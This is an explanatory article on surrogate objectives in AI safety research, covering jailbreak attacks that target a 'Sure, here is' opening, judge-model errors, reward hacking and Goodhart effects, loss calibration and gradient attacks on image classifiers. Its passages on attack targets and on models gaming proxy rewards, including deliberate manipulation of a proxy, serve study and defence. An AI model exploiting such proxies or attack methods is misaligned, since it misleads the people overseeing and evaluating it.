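# Surrogate objectives in AI safety research: how they work, where optimizing them departs from the goal, and how they are checked

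## What a surrogate objective is and why safety research needs one

A surrogate objective, or surrogate for short, is a quantity that researchers optimize in place of one they care about but cannot optimize. Most of machine learning works this way. Developers of a spam filter want it to make few mistakes, but they train it by lowering a smoother quantity that tends to fall when mistakes do. AI safety researchers use surrogates to search for inputs that defeat a model's safeguards, to train models that withstand such inputs, to teach models which answers people prefer, and to remove knowledge from a finished model. A surrogate rarely matches the goal exactly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of next-word prediction, where developers train a model to predict text but want a product that provides accurate and helpful information.

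Suppose a researcher wants to know whether any input can make a chatbot give harmful help. A computer search for such an input needs a number to raise or lower, and nobody has a formula for "harmful". Many automated attacks therefore use a simpler target, which is to make the model likely to begin its response with "Sure, here is" and a restatement of the request. A model that is about to refuse seldom begins that way. *AdvPrefix* (Zhu, Amos and colleagues, 2024) compared this target with what attackers want and found that the two often differ.

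### Goal, surrogate and evaluation metric

The goal is what the researcher wants to be true of the model or wants to find out about it. Here, the researcher wants to find out whether some input gets the model to give harmful help. The surrogate is the probability of the opening phrase. The evaluation metric is what researchers measure after optimization to judge whether they reached the goal. For attacks, it is usually the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which a judge (often another language model) finds the unwanted behavior.

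Zhu and colleagues print two responses that show how the surrogate and the judges can each depart from the goal. Both answer a request about planting a bomb on a plane, and neither would help anyone do harm. The first begins with the target phrase, restates the request and stops, so it fully satisfies the surrogate. The judge models HarmBench and JailbreakBench counted it as unsafe, while a third judge, StrongReject, gave it 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1 and counted it as safe. Here the surrogate departed from the goal, and StrongReject departed from the surrogate. The second response opens slightly differently, with "Sure, here's", and turns the request into a gardening joke about choosing and watering seeds. All three judges counted it as unsafe, StrongReject with a score of 0.93, so all three were wrong about whether the goal was met. An output that improves the surrogate without serving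 the goal, like the truncated first response, is an artifact.

Errors by the judge can distort a whole study. When Zhu and colleagues labelled 800 attack responses by hand, they found a true success rate of about 10% on the model Gemma-2, while existing judges reported rates of up to nearly 40%. The problem is older than AI safety. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) explains that measurement theory separates a construct, such as mathematical ability, from the procedure that measures it, such as an exam. A safety metric is also a measurement procedure, and its result depends on how researchers run it.

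Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, gave five models 313 harmful requests without trying to trick them. When they took one answer per request, always choosing the most probable next word, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers per request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Some of that rise could come from errors by the judge that labelled the answers. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless answer in 5,000 would, over 10,000 answers per request, wrongly flag about 86% of requests. But the same judge flagged only 17.9% of requests for Olmo-3-7B, so its error rate is probably far lower than that. The 1.6% figure is closer to the goal if a developer cares about the typical answer, and the 74.0% figure is closer if the developer cares about the worst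 of many.

A metric can become a surrogate objective. When a team picks the version of its model with the best benchmark score, it has begun to optimize the benchmark. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats benchmark scores and training rewards as a single measurement problem. Both fall under Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

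### Likelihood, gradients and KL divergence

A language model generates text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the prompt and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The model therefore defines a distribution over responses to each prompt, whereas an image classifier gives a single output for each image. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that this difference is a main reason why robustness is hard to define for language models.

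A phrase of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36, the product of the three. Researchers usually work with the natural logarithm of this probability, the log-likelihood, which is −1.02 here. Logarithms turn products into sums and keep the numbers manageable. For example, a response of 100 tokens, each with probability 0.1, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ but a log-likelihood of about −230. Reversing the sign gives the negative log-likelihood, which is a loss, a quantity to minimize. An attacker who finds a prompt that raises the first token's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces the loss on the phrase from 1.02 to 0.43.

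The gradient of a loss is a list of slopes, one for each number the researcher can adjust. If raising one of a model's weights by 0.01 lowers the loss from 1.02 to 1.00, the slope for that weight is about −2, so the training procedure, gradient descent, raises the weight a little further. Software can compute the slopes for billions of weights together. This is a large part of why researchers want a surrogate they can differentiate, even when a more faithful measure is available but has no slope.

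Cross-entropy is a loss that compares a model's probabilities with a target. When there is one correct answer, it equals the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives that answer, so it is 0.22 if the probability is 0.8 and 2.30 if it is 0.1. When the target is a distribution P and the model's distribution is Q, cross-entropy is −Σ P(y) log Q(y), summed over all outcomes y.

KL divergence measures how far one distribution has moved from another:

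KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

Suppose a model refuses a borderline request 90% of the time and complies 10% of the time, and training changes both rates to 50%. With the new distribution as P and the old one as Q, the KL divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. Swapping the two gives about 0.37, so the order matters. Two identical distributions have a divergence of zero.

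Developers use KL divergence to limit how far training moves a model from its starting point. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer, and then train the language model to earn a high score from it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard objective, which is to maximize the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting model. If β is 0.1, moving from 90% refusals to 50% subtracts 0.051 from the objective, so the change raises the objective only if the average reward rises by more than that.

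### Why researchers cannot optimize the goal directly

Many goals are either met or not met, which gives gradient descent no slope to follow. The textbook *Alice's Adventures in a Differentiable Wonderland* (2024) illustrates this with a classifier that should output a positive number for one class and a negative number for the other. The natural loss, known as the 0/1 loss, is 1 for a wrong sign and 0 for a right one. If the correct sign is positive and the output moves from −0.5 to −0.4, the classifier is closer to being right, but the loss is still 1. The slope is zero almost everywhere, so gradient descent cannot improve the classifier. The hinge loss, max(0, 1 − m), replaces the sign with the margin m, which is the output times the correct label of +1 or −1. In the same example, the hinge loss falls from 1.5 to 1.4, so gradient descent has a slope it can use.

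However, a classifier with a lower hinge loss can make more mistakes. A classifier that gets three cases right by a margin of 0.1 each has a total hinge loss of 2.7. Another, with margins of 2, 2 and −0.5, has a total of only 1.5 but gets one case wrong. With more than two classes, the usual replacement for the error count is cross-entropy. Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge describe the approach as choosing a differentiable loss, after which we "cross our fingers and hope to do well in evaluation".

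Other goals depend on human judgment. Schwinn and colleagues point out that raters disagree about what is harmful, and that many responses lie in a gray area between refusing, complying with wrong information, and doing real damage. People also cannot read every response a training run generates. Wang and colleagues write r* for the true reward, which nobody observes, and r̃ for the proxy reward, which is the only one used in training. Developers build r̃ from human annotations, another AI system's labels, or automatic checks.

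Even a researcher with a perfect judge could not compute the ideal loss in the attack case, which is the negative logarithm of the summed probability of every harmful response. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible responses of 100 tokens, too many for any computer to search for the harmful ones. The probability of an opening phrase is also a sum, as Zhu and colleagues note, because it covers every response that starts with the phrase, but the model can compute it without listing those responses. However, this sum includes replies that start with the phrase but only restate the request, and it leaves out every harmful response that starts in some other way.

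Sampling is of limited help when harmful responses are rare. The chance of harmful help is an average of yes-or-no judgments over the model's responses, and it changes smoothly with the model's weights. But if the chance is 1 in 10,000, about 95% of 500-sample batches contain no harmful response and so give the search no direction. To measure such small probabilities, Angell and colleagues sampled from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweighted the results, which let them estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

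The range of possible inputs adds to the difficulty, because a defense should hold against the worst input an attacker could find. Schwinn and colleagues note that computing this worst case exactly is NP-hard in most practical settings, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in general. An attack gives only a lower bound on how badly a model can behave, so a failed attack doesn't show that other attacks would fail. A mathematical certificate gives an upper bound, but certificates are hard to obtain for large language models.

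Even the right loss function becomes a surrogate when the data differ from the situations that matter. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026), in *Alignment via Generalization*, define a learning proxy as a loss function together with a data distribution, and give the example of a car that learns by imitating human drivers. To put numbers on their example, suppose that 9,999 of 10,000 recorded scenes are routine and one is a hazard. Model A's log loss is 0.01 lower than model B's on each routine scene, but in the hazard model A gives the safe maneuver a probability of 0.5, while model B gives it 0.99. Model A gains about 100 on the routine scenes and loses only 0.68 on the hazard, so it scores much better as an imitator even though it is the more dangerous driver.

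The goal of unlearning is hard to optimize directly because it refers to a model that nobody has trained. A developer who wants to remove private records or dangerous knowledge divides the data into a forget set, whose influence they want to remove, and a retain set, whose influence they want to preserve. The usual standard of success is a reference model retrained from scratch without the forget set. Producing that model takes as much compute as starting again, and a developer who had it could deploy it and wouldn't need unlearning.

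Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua observe that the criterion and the desired outcome do coincide when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker decides the result. Few safety goals have such a checker.

### The four areas

The table gives a typical case for each area of safety research in which surrogates play a central part. Individual methods vary.

| Area | Goal | Typical surrogate | Usual evaluation metric |
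|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks | Find out whether some input makes the model give harmful help | Probability of a fixed opening phrase | Attack success rate, according to a judge model or human raters |
| Defenses | No permitted input makes the model misbehave | Loss on the inputs that a known attack produces during training | Attack success rate under a set of test attacks, plus performance on ordinary inputs |
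| Reward modelling | People would approve of the model's answers | Proxy reward minus a KL penalty | Share of comparisons in which people or a judge model prefer the new answers; in some experiments, a trusted "gold" reward |
| Unlearning | The model behaves as if it had never seen the forget set | High loss on the forget set together with low loss on the retain set | Accuracy on questions about both sets; sometimes similarity to a retrained reference model |

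A metric that closely resembles the surrogate is a weak check on it. If a defender trains against one attack and then tests with a similar one, the surrogate and the metric can both improve while a different attack still succeeds.

### The other meaning of "surrogate objective"

In reinforcement learning, "surrogate objective" also names a specific formula for updating a policy, the rule by which a model chooses its next action or token. The best-known version comes from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PPO. Directly measuring the average reward an updated policy would earn would take fresh samples for every candidate update, so the formula reuses samples from the policy before the update. For each action, it multiplies the advantage A, an estimate of how much better the action was than expected, by the ratio r of the action's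 new probability to its old one.

This product tracks the true average reward only near the old policy. PPO therefore uses the smaller of r × A and the same product with r clipped to stay between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, where ε is often 0.2. If A is 2 and r is 1.5, the two values are 3.0 and 2.4. PPO uses 2.4, so raising r above 1.2 does not increase the result. Schulman and colleagues tested this on seven simulated robotics tasks, on a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The clipped formula averaged 0.82, compared with −0.39 for the formula without clipping or a penalty.

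PPO's probability ratio is itself a rough stand-in for how far the policy has moved. Qi, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a token whose probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.01. The ratio is 100, so PPO clips the update, although only about 0.01 of the total probability has moved. If a token's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.80, the ratio is 0.81 and PPO doesn't clip the update, although 0.19 of the total has moved.

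Training a chatbot from human feedback often involves both kinds of surrogate. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, uses "surrogate objective" to mean the learned reward model, which stands in for what people want. PPO's formula then stands in for the average score from that reward model. Either surrogate can fail without the other. A poor policy update tends to make training unstable, whereas with a poor reward model, training can run smoothly and produce high scores for answers that nobody wanted.

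## When optimizing a surrogate is guaranteed to serve the goal

A surrogate is consistent if driving it to its lowest possible value also drives the goal to its best possible value. The best-understood examples come from two-class classification, where the goal is a low error rate and training lowers a smoother loss instead. Common choices are the hinge loss and the logistic loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m is again the margin. Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe (2006), in *Convexity, Classification, and Risk Bounds*, worked out which losses are consistent and how closely each is tied to the error rate.

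### Losses that lead to the lowest error rate

If an input's label is +1 in 70% of cases and −1 in the rest, a classifier that gives it the score α has an average hinge loss of 0.7 × max(0, 1 − α) + 0.3 × max(0, 1 + α). This loss is lowest at α = 1, where it equals 0.6, and it is at least 1 for any score that is zero or negative. Minimizing the hinge loss therefore gives a positive score, which matches the more likely label. Bartlett and colleagues call a loss classification-calibrated if, for every input whose two labels aren't equally likely, the lowest average loss achievable with a zero or wrong-signed score is strictly higher than the lowest achievable with any score.

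Most losses in practical use are convex. The curve of a convex loss never rises above a straight line drawn between two of its points, which makes minimization much easier. Bartlett and colleagues showed that such a loss is calibrated exactly when it has a single, negative slope at zero. The hinge and logistic losses meet this condition. A loss equal to e⁻²ᵐ for negative margins and e⁻ᵐ for positive ones does not, because it has a kink at zero, although it is convex and always falls as the margin grows. For an input that is positive 40% of the time, the average loss is lowest at a score of exactly 0. Training can therefore bring the loss ever closer to its minimum while the score stays slightly above 0, which wrongly labels the input positive.

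The main theorem relates two gaps:

ψ(R(f) − R\*) ≤ R_φ(f) − R_φ\*

Here R(f) is the error rate of the classifier f, and R\* is the lowest error rate any classifier can reach, which is above zero when some inputs have ambiguous labels. R_φ(f) and R_φ\* are the corresponding values for the average surrogate loss. The function ψ depends on the loss. For a calibrated loss, it is zero only at zero, so R(f) must approach R\* as R_φ(f) approaches R_φ\*. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) = θ, so a classifier within 0.01 of the best hinge loss is within one percentage point of the best error rate. For the exponential loss e⁻ᵐ, ψ(θ) = 1 − √(1 − θ²), and the same gap of 0.01 allows an error rate up to 14 percentage points above the best. The logistic loss gives about the same figure. Bartlett and colleagues proved that no stronger bound of this form holds for all data.

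The theorem doesn't guarantee that each reduction in the loss reduces the errors. In the earlier example with three cases, the classifier with the lower hinge loss made the only mistake, yet both classifiers satisfy the bound. Their average losses are 0.5 and 0.9, and the lowest possible loss is 0, so the bound limits their error rates to at most 50% and 90%. Their actual error rates are 33% and 0%.

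A small gap in surrogate loss guarantees a smaller excess classification error when the labels are less ambiguous. *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025) gives a bound for data that meet Massart's noise condition, which requires the more likely label for every input to lead by some minimum amount. If the more likely label is correct at least 80% of the time for every input, an exponential-loss gap of 0.01 limits the excess error to 5 percentage points, compared with 14 without the condition.

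### The same losses under attack

A defender wants the classifier to be right even after an attacker moves the input by up to a distance ε, so the adversarial 0/1 loss counts a mistake if any input within that distance gets the wrong class. Adversarial training instead minimizes the highest surrogate loss within that distance. Bao, Scott and Sugiyama (2020), in *Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Adversarially Robust Classification*, showed that for linear classifiers no convex loss is calibrated for the adversarial 0/1 loss.

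Convex losses can fail under attack when an input's two labels are about equally likely. For such an input, the average loss at score α is half the loss at α plus half the loss at −α, and for a convex loss this sum is always lowest at α = 0. A score near zero does no harm without an attacker, since any answer is wrong half the time. But it is the worst choice when there is one, because a small change to the input changes the predicted class and the classifier can be wrong every time. In one of Bao and colleagues' examples, 10.4% of inputs were close enough to the boundary to be vulnerable after training with a hinge loss, compared with 1.2% for a ramp loss, a non-convex alternative that levels off for large errors.

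Bao and colleagues corrected their paper because the published version used the wrong definition of calibration and wrongly stated that calibration always implies consistency. The main result still holds. They also added a result showing that convex losses can be calibrated if the data satisfy Massart's noise condition.

*Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (Meunier, Ettedgui and colleagues, 2022) extended the negative result from linear classifiers to classifiers of any form. A simple case shows how badly a convex loss can fail. Suppose both classes are equally common and spread evenly over the same ball of radius ε. Always answering +1 gives an error rate of 50%, which an attacker can't raise. Another classifier gives a score of 1/n everywhere except at the center, where it gives −1/n. An attacker can move any positive example to the center and any negative example off the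 center, so this classifier's error rate under attack is 100%. But its worst-case hinge loss is 1 + 1/n. As n grows, this loss approaches 1, the lowest value any classifier can reach on these data.

Shifting a suitable non-convex loss sideways removes the problem. One example is the shifted sigmoid loss, 1/(1 + e^(m − τ)) with τ above zero. If τ is 1, the classifier with the flaw at its center has a loss of about 0.73, while a classifier that confidently answers +1 everywhere has a loss of about 0.5, so the loss now distinguishes them. Meunier and colleagues proved that such losses are calibrated but could not prove consistency, because under attack the best score for one input depends on its neighbors. Frank and Niles-Weed later proved that a loss is consistent under attack for all data exactly when its average on an input whose two labels are equally likely can go below its value at zero.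 The shifted sigmoid meets this condition, but no convex loss does. However, the shifted sigmoid is harder to optimize in practice because it is nearly flat for inputs that the classifier gets badly wrong, which gives gradient descent little direction there.

Convex losses still work for many kinds of data. If the classes are more than 2ε apart, some classifier makes no errors even under attack, and Meunier and colleagues showed that every loss calibrated in the ordinary sense is then consistent. For data that follow a smooth density, Frank (2024) showed in *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* that a convex loss is consistent if and only if the best classifier under attack is essentially unique. For two bell curves of equal width with centers 4 apart, this condition holds whenever ε is below 2, because at 2 the attacker can move both centers to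 the same point. If the curves share a center and differ in width, it holds for every ε. But Frank cites a distribution for which it fails at every ε above zero.

These results apply when the classifier can take any form, but a developer trains within one architecture. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) covers restricted sets of models and finds that the convex losses usual in adversarial training have no useful bound of this type for most sets used in practice. For linear models and networks with one hidden layer, it does prove bounds for the ρ-margin loss, which falls linearly from 1 to 0 as the margin rises from 0 to ρ and is flat elsewhere. *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses* (2021) had already concluded that many common surrogates have no guarantee. A missing guarantee is weaker evidence than an observed failure, since the theorems concern the worst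 possible data. But without a guarantee, a low adversarial training loss can't by itself establish robustness.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

In the results above, the surrogate and the goal use the same labels and differ only in how they penalize mistakes. But a proxy reward can measure something other than the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) sorted the ways such a proxy fails under optimization into four kinds, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) and *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) both summarize.

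In regressional Goodhart, the proxy correlates imperfectly with the goal, so choosing the option with the highest proxy score partly selects for the difference between the two. *Embedded Agency* gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone. In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes beyond the ordinary range in which the correlation holds. In causal Goodhart, the proxy correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length, which may correlate with quality because informative answers tend to be longer, although padding an answer doesn't improve it. In adversarial Goodhart, an agent deliberately manipulates the proxy. The same paper describes the models of its day as unlikely to be capable of this and warns that its measured curves might not hold for models that are capable of it.

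### Why independent noise leaves the goal rising

In the regressional case, the average goal value at a given surrogate score s has an exact formula when the goal value and the noise are both normally distributed. Let the goal value U have mean 0 and variance σ_U², let the noise E be independent of U with mean 0 and variance σ_E², and let the surrogate score be S = U + E.

Choose a constant c so that the remainder U − cS has no correlation with S. The covariance of U with S is σ_U², and the variance of S is σ_U² + σ_E², so c must be σ_U² / (σ_U² + σ_E²). For normal variables, zero correlation implies independence, so knowing the score reveals nothing about the remainder, whose average stays at 0. It follows that

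E[U | S = s] = s × σ_U² / (σ_U² + σ_E²)

If the goal and the noise both have variance 1, the fraction is one half, and a score of 2 predicts a goal value of 1 and noise of 1. If the noise has variance 9 instead, the same score predicts a goal value of 0.2.

The fraction can be small but never negative, so a higher score always predicts a higher goal value. Suppose a developer generates candidate answers and keeps the one with the highest score, with both variances equal to 1. With 10 candidates, the winner has an average score of about 2.2 and an average goal value of about 1.1. With 1,000 candidates, these rise to about 4.6 and 2.3. Selecting on the goal itself from 1,000 candidates would give an average goal value of 3.2. Noise reduces the gain from selection and makes the winner's score overstate its goal value, but selecting from more candidates still improves the goal value on average.

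*Embedded Agency* describes this as the easiest kind to beat, since Bayes' rule can correct for it. The correction affects the choice only when some scores are noisier than others, because equally noisy scores are all multiplied by the same fraction and keep their ranking. For example, a score of 2 with noise variance 1 predicts a goal value of 1.0, while a score of 1.8 with noise variance 0.25 predicts 1.44, so the candidate with the lower score is the better choice.

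### Rare, very large errors

The expected goal value can fall as the score rises if the noise occasionally takes extreme values. Suppose the set-up is the same, except that one score in a thousand carries an error with a standard deviation of 10 instead of 1. The expected goal value is still about 1.0 at a score of 2 and 2.0 at a score of 4, but it drops to about 1.6 at 6 and to less than 0.1 at 8. Ordinary noise so rarely produces a score of 8 that nearly every score that high comes from one of the rare errors.

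El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome of extreme optimization depends on how quickly larger discrepancies between the measure and the goal become rarer (the tail of the discrepancy). They distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, where over-optimizing is useless for the goal, from a strong one, where it is harmful. A production system described in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives a small example of useless optimization. A revised prompt that adopted a judge model's preferred vocabulary raised the judge's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the system identified defects no more precisely than before.

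*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) showed that whether a KL penalty prevents this depends on how quickly large errors become rare. The penalty grows as the model moves away from its starting point. With light-tailed errors, where large errors become rare at least exponentially fast, loosening the penalty lets the best policies reach arbitrarily high true utility. With heavy-tailed errors, where large errors become rare more slowly, some policies get arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart.

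Suppose the chance that an answer's reward is inflated by at least t is 1/t². The starting model produces an answer inflated by a million or more once in a trillion attempts. If training raises the total probability of those answers to 1 in 1,000, the average reward rises by about 1,000 or more. The KL divergence is only about 0.02, so with β at 0.1 the penalty is 0.002. The other 99.9% of answers are the same as before, and average quality hardly changes. If the errors instead follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, answers inflated by a million are so improbable that the same shift requires a KL divergence of about 500 million, and the penalty far exceeds the gain.

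Kwa and colleagues also searched for extreme rewards in existing reward models and found results consistent with light tails. They caution that heavy tails are common in real-world quantities, so future sources of reward may have them.

### Errors in the places where optimization leads

Harm can occur without extreme errors. Wahi built a model with five possible outputs, few enough to calculate everything exactly, and with every reward between 0 and 1.

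| Output | Probability before optimization | True reward | Proxy A | Proxy B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.500 | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 0.300 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 0.160 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| d | 0.035 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.005 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Proxy A greatly overrates d and e, which the starting model rarely produces. Proxy B overrates a, which is the model's most common output and also its worst. Before optimization, the average true reward is 0.31.

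Best-of-n selection optimizes a proxy by drawing n outputs and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. Under proxy A, the true reward rises to a peak of 0.68 at n = 8, because selection mostly replaces a and b with the excellent output c. By n = 100 the true reward has fallen to 0.29, slightly below where it started, while the proxy score has risen from 0.30 to 0.95. With still more samples, e is selected almost every time and the true reward approaches 0.10. Experiments with learned reward models have measured a similar rise and fall. Under proxy B, selection never improves the true reward. Drawing just two outputs cuts it to 0.18 and raises the proxy score from 0.75 to 0.85.

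Distance from the starting model does not explain the difference. Best-of-8 under proxy A has a KL divergence of 1.1 from the starting model and more than doubles the true reward, while best-of-2 under proxy B has a divergence of only 0.17 and cuts it by over 40%. Wahi shows that if the proxy's errors stay within a range of width M, the gap between average proxy and true reward can change by at most M × √(KL/2). For best-of-2 under proxy B, the limit is 0.27 and the actual change is 0.23. Limiting KL limits how much the gap can grow, but it can't ensure that the true reward improves.

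Wahi also tested a narrower method, a rough stand-in for editing a prompt, that could only tilt the probabilities in one fixed pattern and by a limited amount. It ended with a true reward of 0.60 under proxy A, because it couldn't put all the probability on e, and 0.04 under proxy B. Limiting the optimizer helped when the proxy's errors were far from the starting model, but not when they were close to it.

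### How strict a fully safe proxy would have to be

Skalse and colleagues (2022) called a proxy unhackable if no change of policy can raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) report in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* that this condition is very restrictive, because the two rewards must rank all policies identically unless one of them is trivial.

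A proxy that ranks individual answers correctly can still rank policies incorrectly. Suppose three answers have true rewards of 0, 0.5 and 1, and proxy rewards of 0, 0.8 and 1. A policy that always gives the middle answer earns a true reward of 0.5 and a proxy reward of 0.8. A policy that gives the best answer 60% of the time and the worst answer otherwise averages 0.6 on both. Switching from the second policy to the first raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. When a policy can mix answers freely, only a proxy that equals the true reward multiplied by a positive constant, plus or minus a fixed amount, avoids every such conflict.

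This standard is stricter than most developers need, because in practice only the path that training takes matters. The standard rules out a proxy if any change could raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward, even a change that training would never reach. In the example with three answers, an optimizer with no other constraint ends up always giving the best answer, which is optimal under both rewards.

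Karwowski and colleagues (2024) gave a geometric account of that path for sequential decisions. Each policy can be described by a list of how often it takes each action in each situation. The lists that policies can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and each reward increases fastest in a particular direction. As Aouad and colleagues summarize the result, the best policy for the proxy diverges from the best policy for the true reward once optimization reaches a face on which the two rewards disagree.

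The same thing can happen in two dimensions. Suppose accuracy and length each range from 0 to 1, the goal is 2 × accuracy − length, and the proxy is 2 × accuracy + length. Starting from zero on both, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to increase accuracy twice as fast as length. When accuracy reaches its limit of 1, length is 0.5, the proxy is 2.5, and the goal has risen from 0 to 1.5. From there, only more length can raise the proxy, and it lowers the goal. At a length of 1, the proxy is 3 and the goal has fallen to 1. Optimizing the same proxy therefore improves the goal only until accuracy reaches its limit.

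### What the theorems assume and what training does instead

Bartlett and colleagues assume unlimited data and a free choice among all classifiers, which separates the effect of the surrogate from other sources of error. Real training uses a finite sample and a fixed architecture, and stops before reaching the minimum. The adversarial theorems also assume that training finds the worst input within distance ε, which a search algorithm can miss. The attacker in these theorems makes small changes to an input with one of two labels, while someone attacking a chatbot can rewrite the whole prompt.

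Massart's noise condition restores some guarantees for convex losses, but it requires every input to have a clear majority label. Judgments of harm often lack one. When raters are split almost evenly on a response, minimizing a convex loss can produce a score that an attacker can easily overturn.

The results on noisy scores depend on how the errors arise. In the normal model, an answer's error is independent of its quality and of everything else about it. But a learned reward model can make the same error on every answer that shares some feature, such as length, and an optimizer that raises the score will produce more answers with that feature. The bounded rewards in Wahi's model show that light tails don't remove this problem.

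Even with independent, normally distributed true rewards, the amount of preference data limits how much optimization can achieve. Aouad and colleagues proved that the average gain can't exceed σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}), where σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. With 300,000 comparisons and p equal to 1, this bound stops rising at 5.2σ, once K reaches about 13.3. Doubling the comparisons raises that maximum only to 5.3σ.

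The largest gap between theory and practice is that the guarantee covers only data like the reward model's training data. Developers usually train a reward model to predict which of two answers a person preferred, by minimizing the logistic loss. That loss is calibrated, so with enough data and a flexible enough model, the predictions become as accurate as possible on average over pairs like those in the data. Training the language model then shifts its output toward answers with the highest predicted reward. Answers that the reward model scores too highly are more likely to be among them. A type of answer that appears in one training pair in 10,000 barely affects the reward model's average accuracy, but it can become the most common type after optimization.

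## Attack losses for image classifiers and the defenses that only blocked gradients

The theorems on classifiers under attack assume the worst input is given, but a real attacker has to search for it, which requires a separate surrogate objective. The attacker of an image classifier wants a small change to the image that makes the classifier choose the wrong label. Researchers usually limit the change to each color value to ε, often 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. They also usually assume a white-box attacker, who knows the model's weights and can compute its gradients. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the model still labels correctly under attack, so measuring it with a weak attack gives too high a figure.

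The predicted label gives the attacker no useful gradient, for the same reason that the 0/1 loss gives none in training. Attackers therefore increase a smoother loss that tends to be high when the label is wrong. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). At each step, it computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the loss, and moves any pixel that has changed by more than ε back to that limit. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) takes one large step instead.

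### Three losses and a saturated softmax

A classifier gives each class a score, or logit, and chooses the class with the highest one. The softmax function converts logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. If z_y is the logit of the correct class, the cross-entropy loss is

log Σ exp(z_j) − z_y

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, proposed a margin loss computed from the logits, without the softmax. In its simplest form, it is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the true class's logit, so it is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, divided this margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits to get the difference of logits ratio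 (DLR) loss.

Suppose a classifier gives an image logits of 5, 3 and 1, and the first class is correct. Brightening one pixel lowers the first logit and raises the second, each at a rate of 1. A second classifier is identical except that it multiplies every logit by 100. The two always choose the same class, so they are equally easy to fool.

| Loss | Value, original | Slope, original | Value, logits × 100 | Slope, logits × 100 |
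|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin | −2 | 2 | −200 | 200 |
| DLR | −0.5 | 0.375 | −0.5 | 0.375 |

In the second classifier, the probability of the second class is about e⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷. Most models use a number format that can't represent anything that small, so the computer rounds it to zero and the correct class gets a probability of exactly 1. The softmax is then saturated, and the slopes of the cross-entropy loss are zero. PGD uses only the sign of each slope, so it can work with a tiny slope but not with a slope of zero. The margin loss still gives the right direction. Croce and Hein note that extreme rescaling could in principle defeat the margin loss too, whereas the DLR loss doesn't change with scale.

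Defensive distillation, an early defense, worked largely through this effect. It trains a second network on a first network's output probabilities, and it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained that distillation makes the logits very large. When they shrank the logits and made two other minor changes, a standard attack succeeded on 96.4% of images.

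The choice of loss also matters for undefended models. Carlini and Wagner compared seven losses on handwritten digits, including the same margin formula applied to probabilities and to logits. With randomly chosen target classes, the probability version found an adversarial example for 44% of images and the logit version for 100%. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time, but it needed changes about 25% larger than the logit version did.

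Croce and Hein found that the choice of loss makes a moderate difference on average but a very large one for some models. Across 43 models, average robust accuracy under their improved PGD was 54.0% with cross-entropy and 48.5% with DLR. For one defense, it was 89.5% with cross-entropy and 0% with a version of DLR that targets specific wrong classes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a more recent case, in which classifiers for marked ballots were so confident that rounding reduced their gradients to zero. A modified DLR loss overcame this.

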